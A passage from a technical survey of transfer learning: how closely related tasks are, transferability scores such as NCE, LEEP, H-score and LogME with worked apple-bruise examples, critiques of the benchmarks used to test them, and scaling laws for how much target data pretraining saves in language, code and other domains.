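Most of these pairs make sense, but the top one is less obvious. Training on filling in patches helped the model put image parts in order more than training on jigsaws did. Of the 19 targets with more than 100 test questions, only five improved significantly from any source, and reading text was not among them.

Three targets (counting, judging distances and ordering) each gained significantly from 11 or 12 of the 19 sources, for a total of 35 gains. That is too many to be chance, because if no source had any effect, a test at the 5 percent level would flag only about 18 of the map's 361 cells, in either direction. But a target that improves after about a dozen different kinds of training probably benefits from almost any extra visual practice. If so, the map reflects how improvable each target is more than how close it is to each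 source.

Ge and colleagues also measured how much target data a well-matched source can save, using two puzzles that the model could answer either with an image or in words. On a puzzle about putting zoomed views in order, training on 100,000 image examples and then 1,000 examples in words matched training on 10,000 examples in words alone. On jigsaws, 3,000 examples in words after the image training matched 10,000 alone. Training BAGEL on the image version first therefore cut the number of examples needed in words by a factor of about ten for the first puzzle and three for the second. Plotting the target data needed against task distance would require measurements like these, but they made them only for pairs in which the source and target are the same puzzle.

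The order of training also mattered. Mixing both kinds of example from the beginning gave weaker or less stable gains, as did freezing the two tasks' shared weights during the first stage.

To explain the differences between pairs, they compared gradients, the directions in which each task would push the model's weights. They computed the gradients before the extra training, on a small group of weights where those of the two tasks had agreed most. Across 133 pairs, the more closely the two gradients pointed the same way, the larger the gain, with a correlation of 0.529, which accounts for about 28 percent of the variation between pairs. When results were averaged over all the sources for each of seven targets, the correlation rose to 0.795, so gradients were better at identifying which targets gain from extra training than at matching a particular source to a particular target.

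## Prediction: scores that rate transfer before any fine-tuning

Running every transfer, as Taskonomy did, is slow, but computing a transferability score takes minutes. A typical score requires only one pass of the labelled target data through a pretrained network, and it measures how well the network's outputs or features correspond to the labels.

The packing shed's staff might have twenty pretrained networks and want the best one for finding bruises. Researchers designed most scores for this choice between models. But the staff might instead have one network and want to know which of several jobs it would adapt to most easily. A score that ranks jobs comes closer to measuring how much work it takes to redirect a model, and a score that is good at choosing models can be bad at ranking jobs.

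### Comparing labels

The simplest score doesn't use a network at all. Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, took two tasks that share the same images and measured how much an image's source label reveals about its target label. Let $\hat P(y,z)$ be the share of images with target label $y$ and source label $z$. The negative conditional entropy, or NCE, is

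$$\mathrm{NCE} = -H(Y \mid Z) = \sum_{y,z} \hat P(y,z)\,\log\frac{\hat P(y,z)}{\hat P(z)}$$

The NCE is zero if the source label always determines the target label, and it becomes more negative as the target label becomes more uncertain given the source label. Suppose half the apples are red and half green, and 90 percent of the red ones but only 10 percent of the green ones are bruised. With natural logarithms, the NCE from color to bruises is $0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 = -0.33$. If half the apples of each color were bruised, color would not help predict bruises and the NCE would be $-0.69$.

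Tran and colleagues proved that this number gives a lower bound on how well transfer works. If a network trained on the source task keeps its features frozen and has its output layer retrained on the target task, its average log-probability for the correct target label is at least the original network's average log-probability for the correct source label plus the NCE. In the color example, a source figure of $-0.10$ guarantees a target figure of at least $-0.43$, or a typical probability of at least about 65 percent for the right answer. The proof constructs an output layer that predicts the source label and uses the table of counts to translate it into a target label. The best retrained layer must do at least as well.

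A high NCE guarantees good transfer only on the training images, and a low NCE doesn't imply bad transfer. A network trained to sort apples by orchard might have learned to detect brown patches, which would help it identify bruises even if every orchard had the same share of bruised apples. The NCE can also be high for a trivial reason. If every photograph had its own source label, the score would be zero, its maximum, for any target.

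### LEEP by hand

The NCE requires both tasks to label the same images, which is rare. LEEP (Log Expected Empirical Prediction), introduced by Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), removes this requirement by using the pretrained network's predictions as the source labels. Suppose the shed has a network that can only tell plums from pears, and runs four apple photographs through it. The network's answers will be wrong, but they may still be useful if bruised apples look more like plums.

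| Photograph | True label | "Plum" | "Pear" | Probability for true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bruised | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | Bruised | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Sound | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 4 | Sound | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The third and fourth columns are the network's output. We then build a table that gives the probability of each target label for each source label. The "plum" probabilities add up to 2.0, of which the bruised apples contribute 1.6, so the table assigns "plum" a probability of 0.8 for bruised and 0.2 for sound. In the same way, it assigns "pear" a probability of 0.8 for sound.

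The last column applies this table to each photograph. For the first, the probability of "bruised" is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. LEEP is the average logarithm of that column:

$$\mathrm{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log\sum_{z}\hat P(y_i \mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z$$

where $\theta(x_i)_z$ is the network's probability for source label $z$ on photograph $x_i$. Here it comes to $-0.39$. A network that answered "half plum, half pear" every time would get $-0.69$, the same as guessing.

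*PACTran* (2022) points out that LEEP's translation table isn't necessarily the best one. In the example, a table in which "plum" always means bruised and "pear" always means sound would give the true labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, for an average logarithm of $-0.23$, compared with $-0.39$ for LEEP. The example also contradicts a bound in the LEEP paper, which puts LEEP at or above the NCE plus the average log-probability of the network's top answers. The top answers match the true labels perfectly, so the NCE is zero and the bound is $-0.23$, which is higher than LEEP. A different bound in the LEEP paper does hold. If the possible output layers include LEEP's own predictor, retraining the output layer gives an average log-probability at least as high as LEEP. *PACTran* also criticizes LEEP for using the same images to build the table and to test it, which makes LEEP behave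 more like an error on training data than an error on new data.

### Comparing features

Networks pretrained without labels have no source classes to translate, and the NCE and LEEP ignore most of what a network has learned. Other scores use the features just below the output layer. The H-score measures how much of the variation in the features lies between the target classes. *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025) gives it as

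$$H(f) = \mathrm{tr}\Big(\mathrm{cov}(f(X))^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Y]\big)\Big)$$

The first covariance describes how the features vary overall, and the second describes how the class averages differ. Suppose the only feature is a brown-patch detector that averages 3 on bruised apples and 1 on sound ones, with a variance of 1 within each group. If the groups are equal in size, the variance between them is also 1, so the total variance is 2 and the H-score is 0.5. When there are many features, the inverse covariance prevents two copies of the same feature from counting twice.

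The H-score can't exceed the number of classes minus one, but with few images it can reach that maximum whatever the labels are. With 2,000 features and 200 photographs, there are usually enough features to separate any labelling of the photographs. The covariance of the features then has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives the maximum score. *Newer is not always better* (2021) attributes the H-score's instability to poor covariance estimates. It proposes shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler one, and the improved H-score often beat newer scores.

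You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, dealt with overfitting in another way. They put a layer of weights $w$ on top of the frozen features, but instead of finding the best weights, they average over all possible weights:

$$p(y \mid F) = \int p(w)\,p(y \mid F, w)\,dw$$

Here $F$ is the matrix of features, with one row for each of $n$ images and one column for each of $D$ features. The average is the evidence. It is high only if a large share of plausible output layers explains the labels, so a network gains little from features that could fit any labelling. You and colleagues assume that the weights are normally distributed with variance $1/\alpha$ and the label noise has variance $1/\beta$. The logarithm of the evidence is then

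$$\mathcal{L} = \frac n2\log\beta + \frac D2\log\alpha - \frac n2\log 2\pi - \frac\beta2\lVert Fm-y\rVert^2 - \frac\alpha2 m^\top m - \frac12\log|A|$$

with $A = \alpha I + \beta F^\top F$ and $m = \beta A^{-1}F^\top y$. The squared terms penalize misfit and large weights, and the last term penalizes flexibility. LogME is the highest value of $\mathcal{L}$ over $\alpha$ and $\beta$, divided by $n$. For a classification task, they turn each class into a column of zeros and ones, score each column as if it held measurements, and average the results. They reported speedups of up to 3,000 times over fine-tuning every candidate.

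The scores thus rest on different ideas of similarity:

| Score | What it uses | When source and target count as close |
|---|---|---|
| NCE | Source and target labels | The source label reveals the target label |
| LEEP | The network's source-class probabilities | The network already sorts target images into their classes, under other names |
| H-score | Features | Class averages differ more than the features vary within classes |
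| LogME | Features | Many plausible weighted sums of the features fit the labels |

The last two are close relatives of feature overlap, estimated from a sample of target data.

### Allowing for fine-tuning

All four scores treat the network as fixed, whereas full fine-tuning changes its features. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues, 2024) describes an odd result of ignoring this change. If only the quality of the existing features mattered, the best source for any target would be a network already trained on that target. In practice, networks pretrained on other data often beat networks trained only on the target.

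A few scores try to model how fine-tuning changes the features. SFDA (2022) first projects the features into a space that separates the target classes better, as fine-tuning tends to do. NCTI (2023) measures how far the features are from their typical state at the end of training, when the features of each class cluster tightly around their average. Juodelyte and colleagues combine a projection of the features with the gradients in the first two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns. The gradients show how strongly the target data would push those layers to change. Juodelyte and colleagues also place LogME in this group, but it fits poorly, since You and colleagues, who introduced LogME, state that their network is a fixed feature extractor.

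Another approach is to fine-tune briefly and measure how far the weights move. In *Benchmarking Transferability*, Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025) have the pretrained network label the target images, then train it on those labels for two passes through the data. They take a smaller movement as a sign of better transfer. The method needs no target labels and takes about five to seven minutes per dataset when every layer is trained.

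### Choosing a model

In *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent test, with more than 42,000 experiments covering 12 target datasets and 23 scores, including several distances between image sets. In one part of the study, they fine-tuned 11 network designs pretrained on ImageNet on every target, then compared the ranking by final accuracy with the ranking from each score.

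They measured agreement with weighted Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 like the ordinary version but gives more weight to pairs involving the best models. With 11 models, the best one appears in 10 of the 55 pairs, but those pairs account for 40 percent of the total weight. A score that identified the best model and ordered the rest at random would therefore average about 0.40.

They also tried a much simpler method. They set aside a fifth of the labelled target images and gave each the most common label among its 200 nearest neighbors in the other four-fifths, measuring distance with the pretrained features. The score is the accuracy of these guesses. The table shows results for five of the targets. The retinal images come from a contest on detecting blindness.

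| Score | Caltech-101 (objects) | CIFAR-100 (objects) | Aircraft models | Retinal images | Aerial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | 0.54 | 0.90 | −0.17 | 0.25 | −0.66 |
| LEEP | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.08 | −0.36 |
| LogME | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.59 | −0.26 |
| H-score | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.44 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| SFDA | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

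These figures are for final accuracy. NCE ranked the models very well on CIFAR-100, but its correlation with accuracy was negative on aerial images. Some of this difference is noise, because only 11 models were compared. An uninformative score would have an ordinary Kendall's tau between about −0.46 and 0.46 in 95 percent of cases, and the weighted version varies more. LogME's −0.26 on aerial images could therefore easily be chance.

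On average, the scores do only slightly worse on the targets that look least like ImageNet. The mean over the 16 previously published scores is 0.10 on aerial images and 0.18 on retinal images, the two lowest of the 12 targets. But it is only 0.20 on birds, even though ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, and it is 0.20 on textures and 0.21 on aircraft. The pattern also doesn't hold for every score, since SFDA did better on the retinal and aerial images than on any other target. So the scores aren't reliably worse on unusual targets, but someone choosing a model for one has little reason to trust a particular score in advance.

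How well these scores work also depends on the source dataset. Kazemi and colleagues repeated the usual comparison with networks pretrained on smaller datasets. ETran, one of the strongest scores for ImageNet networks, had an average correlation of 0.56 when the source was ImageNet and 0.14 when it was CIFAR-100. LogME's correlation roughly halved. Their own score, which measures how far the weights move, was weaker than ETran, SFDA and LogME for ImageNet networks and slightly better than all three for CIFAR-100 networks.

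A score can predict accuracy well when only the output layer is retrained but poorly under full fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues ranked nine ImageNet networks for use on CIFAR-100. LEEP predicted their accuracies well when only the output layer was retrained, but neither LEEP nor the scores it was compared with did so when every layer was. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* that an earlier study of hundreds of thousands of transfers found that a score's apparent quality depends heavily on the choice of source models, targets and evaluation method.

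### A ranking that ignores the target

Many papers on transferability scores use roughly the same benchmark, with 11 ImageNet networks and a set of familiar image datasets as targets. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, tried a "score" that pays no attention to the target. (SITE stands for source-independent transferability estimation, which uses the pretrained network but not its training data.) They put the 11 networks in one fixed order, mostly by size, starting with ResNet-152 and ending with two small networks for mobile devices. They then used that order for every target:

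| Method | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Food | Aircraft | Pets | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-score | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| LogME | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Fixed order | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

No score beat the fixed order of networks on any target. This was possible because ResNet-152 is the best network on eight of the benchmark's ten datasets. Singh and colleagues designed the order with hindsight to exploit the leaderboard, so it doesn't prove that anyone could have written it down beforehand. Still, it shows that nearly all the differences between these networks are the same from one target to the next.

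The same is true of language models. Singh and colleagues reprint the accuracies from LogME's tests on these models, where RoBERTa came first on every task. Four of the models have results on all six tasks, which range from judging grammar to recognizing paraphrases. Ranking the four by their results on the first task gives the correct order for 34 of the 36 model pairs across the six tasks.

Among these targets, a network's ability to adapt seems to depend little on the target, so ResNet-152 can be called better than ResNet-50 without naming a target, at least for sorting photographs into categories. The evidence for this is weaker than a correlation of 0.91 suggests, because the fixed order depends on having small and large versions of the same design. When Singh and colleagues removed the four largest ResNets and DenseNets, leaving one network per family, the scores mostly got much worse.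 Every score fell below 0.6 except on textures and pets. They don't report how the fixed order does on the seven remaining networks, so its success may mean little more than that bigger networks are better. All 11 networks were also pretrained on the same dataset, ImageNet.

More importantly, networks can keep the same ranking across tasks however steeply the number of examples they need rises. Suppose one network needs 100 examples to learn to spot bruised apples and 10,000 to spot a failing motor, while another needs 200 and 20,000. The first network ranks higher on both tasks, yet each network needs 100 times as many examples for the motor as for the apples.

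When networks have the same size but different sources, their ranking varies more from target to target. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 versions of one network, ResNet-18, on each of eight medical targets. One version was pretrained on ImageNet and the others on medical datasets. The ImageNet version had the highest accuracy on four targets, including breast ultrasound and blood cells, but ranked tenth on one set of abdominal scans, with 81.0 percent against 89.7 percent for a version pretrained on slides of colon tissue. These results suggest that much of what looks target-neutral in the standard benchmark comes from the size and design of the network, and that the benefit of what a network learned from its source depends more on the target.

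### Ranking targets for one model

For redirection cost, the more useful test keeps the network fixed and orders the targets. An easy way to do well on such a test is to count classes, because sorting pictures into two classes is easier than sorting them into 100. Nguyen and colleagues tested LEEP on 200 tasks made by drawing random classes from CIFAR-100. The correlations below are with accuracy after transfer:

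| Source | Target tasks | Output layer only | Every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2 to 100 classes, all images | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 5 classes, 250 images | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 to 100 classes, all images | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 classes, 250 images | 0.74 | 0.40 |

The correlations were lower when every task had five classes, though those tasks also had fewer images, which adds noise. When Sorkhei and colleagues varied only the number of classes in a target, that number alone predicted the order of the final accuracies as well as any score did, with a correlation of 0.98.

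The formulas suggest why some scores fail badly when targets differ in their number of classes. If the features are useless and the target has $K$ equally common classes, the NCE and LEEP both equal $-\ln K$, which falls from −0.69 with two classes to −4.61 with 100, as accuracy also falls. But LogME equals $\tfrac12\ln(K/2\pi e)$, which rises from −1.07 to 0.88. It rises because LogME fits a column of zeros and ones for each class, and with many classes these columns are mostly zeros, which makes them easy to fit. The ceiling of the H-score also rises with the number of classes. In the experiment that varied only the number of classes, the correlation with accuracy was −0.24 for LogME and −0.71 for the H-score. *Newer is not always better* reports trouble for the NCE and LEEP too when class counts differ, and recommends comparing scores with accuracy relative to a baseline.

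Relative accuracy is also closer to the question of what pretraining contributes. Sorkhei and colleagues trained the same networks from random weights and defined the gain as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with pretraining} - \text{accuracy from scratch}}{\text{accuracy with pretraining}}$$

They then ordered the 12 targets for each of four sources (ImageNet, scenes, birds, and a broad collection of plants and animals). The table gives the correlations averaged over the four:

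| Score | Final accuracy | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| LEEP | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| NCE | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| H-score | −0.43 | 0.34 |
| LogME | −0.47 | −0.13 |
| Average of five image distances | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Fewer classes | 0.55 | −0.63 |

The nearest-neighbor score predicted the gain very well when the researchers computed it for both the pretrained and the random network and put the two numbers into the formula above. The results for LEEP and the NCE are harder to interpret because these scores are negative, so the formula can reverse their order. For example, if the NCE is −0.6 for a random network, a pretrained network with −0.2 gets $(-0.2+0.6)/(-0.2) = -2$, while a worse one with −0.4 gets a higher value, −0.5. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores first, this reversal could explain why the NCE averaged 0.45 at predicting which of the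 11 designs would be most accurate on a target but −0.47 at predicting which would gain most.

The row for image distances is direct evidence about task distance, because these distances compare the source and target images without using any transfer results. Pretraining tended to help less when they were larger. The number of classes predicts the gain from pretraining nearly as well, without using any images. Targets with more classes gained more (correlation 0.63), probably because they are harder to learn from scratch.

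A separate experiment used a dataset with the same 345 categories in six styles, such as sketches and paintings. The average distance still had a correlation of 0.55 with the gain, and the nearest-neighbor score had one of 0.59, though these figures are rough because each comparison had only five or six targets. The one-way distance of Mensink and colleagues had a correlation of 0.65 across the 12 varied targets but only 0.26 across styles. Pretraining seems to help less when the target is farther from the source, but no single way of measuring that distance worked throughout.

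### How much the sample matters

A developer usually has only a small sample of target data, and a small sample can change how a score ranks the pretrained networks. Claßen and colleagues tested seven scores on random subsets of their medical targets, with five draws at each size and the same mix of classes. On the smallest subset of the breast ultrasound data, about 27 images, LogME ranked the network pretrained on blood cells first in four draws and last in the other. LEEP, the most stable score on small samples, ranked it last every time.

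Using larger subsets of the training data made the rankings steadier but not more accurate. Even when the scores used all the training data, the rankings agreed poorly with the order after real fine-tuning on all eight targets.

The order after fine-tuning, against which the scores are judged, is also unreliable. The researchers ranked the fine-tuned networks by both accuracy and AUROC, the chance that a network rates a random positive case above a random negative one. AUROC is less sensitive to uneven class sizes. For breast ultrasound, the network pretrained on colon tissue was second by accuracy and eleventh by AUROC. That test set has only 156 images, and four of the sources tied on accuracy. For blood cells, every source reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, so the order depends on tiny differences that no score could predict and that hardly matter.

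These scores also can't detect negative transfer, because they rank candidates against each other and don't compare them with training from scratch. Claßen and colleagues mention that, for each of the three sets of abdominal scans, a network trained only on that set did slightly better than all their fine-tuned ones, though the training set-ups differed. Even the top-ranked source for those targets would not have been worth using.

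### Order and size

Singh and colleagues also tested whether a larger gap in score between two networks means a larger gap in accuracy, and found that the two gaps were only weakly related for nearly all the scores. On the pets dataset, for example, a LogME gap of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of either 0.5 or 2.5 percentage points. A developer therefore can't use the score to decide whether a better network is worth twice the computation.

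The scores are a less direct guide to how much effort it takes to redirect a model, because they forecast accuracy after fine-tuning on a fixed dataset. Nguyen and colleagues came closer by measuring training time. They divided small target tasks into five groups by LEEP score, trained a reference network from scratch on each task, and counted how many passes through the data the fine-tuned network needed to match it. On average, the fine-tuned networks needed fewer passes on tasks with higher scores, and went on to beat the reference by more. Even in the lowest-scoring group, they caught up in far fewer passes than the reference had taken.

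So LEEP can order targets by training time, at least in groups. But the tasks were all sets of CIFAR-100 or clothing pictures, and the reference changed from task to task, so the passes measure how quickly the model caught up with a different reference each time. The results don't show whether training time grows in proportion to the score or much faster. The usual tests can't show this either, because they rely on rank correlations.

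### Language models

Developers of language models want a similar forecast, because fine-tuning every candidate is expensive and pretraining can run for months. The standard measure during pretraining is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that come next. Across models of different sizes, lower perplexity goes with better results after fine-tuning. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this also holds between models of the same size.

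They trained 50 variants of a model with a billion weights, varying the training objective, the mixture of text and how they filtered it. They fine-tuned every variant on commonsense reasoning and on answering questions, both from supplied documents and from memory. The table shows how often, across the 1,225 pairs of variants, each indicator correctly predicted which variant would do better after fine-tuning. Guessing would be right half the time.

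| Indicator | Commonsense | From documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the next word | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot commonsense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot from documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |

"Few-shot" means the model was given one or five worked examples in its prompt and had no fine-tuning. Ordinary perplexity did worse than guessing, so choosing the variant with the higher perplexity would have been right about two times in three. This is probably partly because the variants had different training objectives. Some were trained to predict the next word, which is what ordinary perplexity measures, while others were trained to fill in missing passages, which may be better preparation for fine-tuning. Perplexity would then partly reflect which objective a model was trained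 on. It might do better among models that were all trained to predict the next word.

Few-shot results, from testing on a task with a few worked examples, gave the best forecast for that same task in only one of the three tasks. Few-shot results on questions with documents predicted the outcome for memory questions far better than few-shot results on memory questions did. A classifier that combined all five indicators was right for 73 to 75 percent of pairs. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on the outcomes for one task and used it on another, it was still 71 to 73 percent accurate.

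Some of the qualities that make a model good to fine-tune therefore seem to be shared between tasks, much as in the image benchmark, though all three tasks here involve answering questions in text. The forecasts were also more reliable when the two models' results were far apart than when they were nearly equal. Zeng and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to narrow a list of candidates before fine-tuning the few that remain.

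## Controlled experiments: how much target data language pretraining saves

Ranking candidate models doesn't tell a developer how many examples the best one will need. Researchers can measure this directly for language models because the task is always to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), whatever the language. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so losses on English, Python and Swahili are in the same unit, unlike losses on the depth maps and room labels in Taskonomy. Researchers can fine-tune a pretrained model on a little target text, train the same model from scratch on much more, and compare how much text each needs to reach the same loss.

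### A saving measured in characters

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did this for Python code. They trained transformers, the network design behind most language models, in sizes spanning four orders of magnitude. Some started from random weights, while others had first trained on English text or on equal parts English text and code in other programming languages such as C and Java. All then trained on varying amounts of Python.

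They expressed the saving as effective data transferred, the extra Python that a network of the same size would have needed from scratch. When target data are scarce, it follows a simple law:

$$D_T = k\, D_F^{\alpha}\, N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_T$ is the effective data transferred and $D_F$ the fine-tuning data, both in characters, and $N$ is roughly the number of weights. The fitted constants are $k = 19{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.18$ for transfer from text to Python, and $k = 210{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.096$ when the pretraining mix also includes other code. In both cases $\beta$ is 0.38. "Scarce" means at most a tenth of the data a network of that size needs to come within about 1 percent of its best possible loss.

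For a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, $N^{0.38}$ is about 774 and $D_F^{0.18}$ is about 9.7, so the law gives a saving of 142 million characters from pretraining on text, or roughly 470 times the fine-tuning data. The paper's plot for this network shows a saving of about 1,000 times, so a law fitted across a wide range of sizes can evidently be off by a factor of two at a single point. When the pretraining data also includes code, the law gives a saving of about 1,800 times.

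The table applies the law to the same network with more Python:

| Python for fine-tuning | Saved by text | Multiple | Saved by text and code | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 470 | 545 million | 1,800 |
| 3 million | 215 million | 72 | 680 million | 230 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 | 849 million | 28 |

The multiple falls quickly because the saving itself grows slowly. For the network pretrained on text, fine-tuning on a hundred times as much Python raises the saving only 2.3-fold. Most of the saving comes with the first few examples. To match a network trained from scratch on twice as much Python as before, the text-pretrained network needs about 40 times as much fine-tuning data.

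Pretraining saves more data for larger networks. Ten times as many weights raises the saving 2.4-fold, about as much as a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data does after text pretraining. Networks trained from scratch on a fixed, small amount of Python eventually stop improving as they get bigger, while pretrained ones keep improving. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated the law to a network the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with one character of fine-tuning data, and estimated a saving of 370 million characters from pretraining on text and 4.1 billion from text and code. They call these estimates speculative because they extrapolate by two orders of magnitude in model size and five in data.

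Some of the saving could have come from Python that was already in the English text. Before any fine-tuning, the larger networks did about as well on Python as networks trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of the pretraining text. To test whether the Python already in the text explained this, the researchers mixed in another 0.3 percent. If it were the full explanation, the equivalent amount of from-scratch training data should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, so the researchers concluded that most of the saving was real transfer from text.

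### Whether the exponent measures distance

Hernandez and colleagues proposed $\alpha$ as a measure of how close the source is to the target, with a smaller $\alpha$ meaning closer. It depends on the direction of transfer, so going from Python to English would have its own $\alpha$, which they didn't measure. The measure is appealing because it can be estimated from a few fine-tuning runs that take little compute.

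The evidence for this reading comes from two sources and one target, and $k$ changed along with $\alpha$. The mixed source's whole advantage comes from $k$, which is 11 times larger with code in the mix. The smaller exponent reduces the advantage over text from 3.8-fold at 300,000 characters to 2.6-fold at 30 million. A distance that left out $k$ would miss most of what makes one source better than another. And because $\alpha$ comes from transfer runs, it is as circular as Taskonomy's affinities.

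A study of heart recordings found the opposite pattern, with larger exponents on fine-tuning data for tasks closer to the pretraining task. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, fitted the same law to transformers pretrained to recognise six heart conditions and then fine-tuned on six other tasks. The exponent on fine-tuning data was between 1.78 and 2.59 for three tasks with similar diagnostic standards, and 0.42 for detecting structural heart disease, which is further from the pretraining task. The exponent on model size was negative for every target task, so smaller pretrained models saved relatively more data.

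An exponent above 1 means that the multiple grows as target data accumulate. This can't continue for long, because a network trained from scratch on enough data eventually catches up. Li and colleagues also took their points from smoothed curves, so the exact values aren't very reliable, but the reversal is too large to ignore. Unless the two settings can be reconciled, neither exponent can be used as a measure of distance across fields.

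In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) measured a different exponent, which describes how fast the best network size grows with the computing budget. They used simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. For networks trained from scratch, the best size grows as the budget to the power 0.517. Pretraining only on jets from light quarks and gluons, which resemble few of the ten target classes, lowered the loss but barely changed the exponent (0.526). Adding jets from the decay of hypothetical heavier particles, which look more like the target classes, cut it to 0.224. With ten times the budget, the best network should then be 1.7 times larger instead of 3.3 times, and the rest of the budget should go to more data. The combined pretraining data was also more varied, so the experiment can't separate the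 effect of variety from that of similarity to the target classes. Unlike in the heart study, pretraining on the combined data lowered the loss more for larger networks than for smaller ones.

### The transfer gap

To see how cost changes with the target, one needs several targets. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took one open language model, Pythia, with 2.8 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on five kinds of data. The model's developers had saved copies of it throughout pretraining on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Barnett used 15 of these copies and ten amounts of fine-tuning data for each target, 750 runs in all, and fitted a formula that other researchers had proposed for image models:

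$$L(p,f) = \left(A\,p^{-\alpha} + G\right) f^{-\beta} + E$$

$L$ is the loss on the target after $p$ steps of pretraining and fine-tuning on $f$ tokens. $E$ is the floor, the loss that remains with unlimited data. $G$ is the transfer gap. More pretraining shrinks the first term in the brackets towards zero, but $G$ stays, and only target data can reduce what it contributes. (The letters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different meanings here from those in the law for Python.)

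| Target | Transfer gap $G$ | Fine-tuning exponent $\beta$ | Floor $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 |
| Enron company emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 |
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 |

The order is odd for a measure of distance. The encyclopedia has the largest gap, although it is ordinary English prose, which GPT-3.5 wrote about invented people in a fantasy world. By this measure, the cat genome is closer to the Pile than the Enron emails are, even though the genome isn't language and the Pile contains the emails.

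Barnett explains the genome's small gap by its high floor. The model can learn little about the sequence, so pretraining can't miss much. By the same reasoning, a file of random digits would show excellent transfer. The gap therefore depends on both how unfamiliar the target is and how much there is to learn in it. A simulation kept events in the encyclopedia consistent across entries, and the model could learn about that world only from the entries.

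The exponent on pretraining varied much less between targets, from 0.61 to 0.76, so the part of the loss that pretraining can remove shrank at a similar rate for every target, though the size of that part differed. At the end of Pythia's 143,000 steps, the fitted constants imply that unlimited further pretraining would remove about 20 percent of the remaining excess loss on mathematics papers but only 2 percent on the encyclopedia. In this model, more text of the same kind does almost nothing for a target with a wide gap.

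The fits are good, but the experiments were small. The largest fine-tuning set was 1,100 tokens, fewer than a thousand words, and they all used the same size of model. Barnett suggests that larger models may have smaller gaps, but didn't test this.

### Languages as sources and targets

There are many more human languages to use as targets, and linguists have classified them without reference to neural networks. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion weights, and includes a map of how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others.

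The map rests on a transfer score. Train one model on a target language alone for $d$ tokens and note its loss. Then train another model of the same size on a half-and-half mixture of source and target, and count the tokens $\sigma$ that it needs to reach that loss:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{\sigma - 2d}{d}$$

When $d$ is 42 billion tokens, a mixed model that needs 84 billion has seen 42 billion in the target language. The source language neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. If the model needs only 63 billion, the source saved a quarter of the target text, and the score is 0.5. A negative score means interference.

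The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. By the formula, the typical mixed model needed about 12 percent more target text than a model trained on the target alone when the script matched, and about 20 percent more when it didn't. Sharing a language family also helped, but less than sharing a script. Related pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian, had positive scores.

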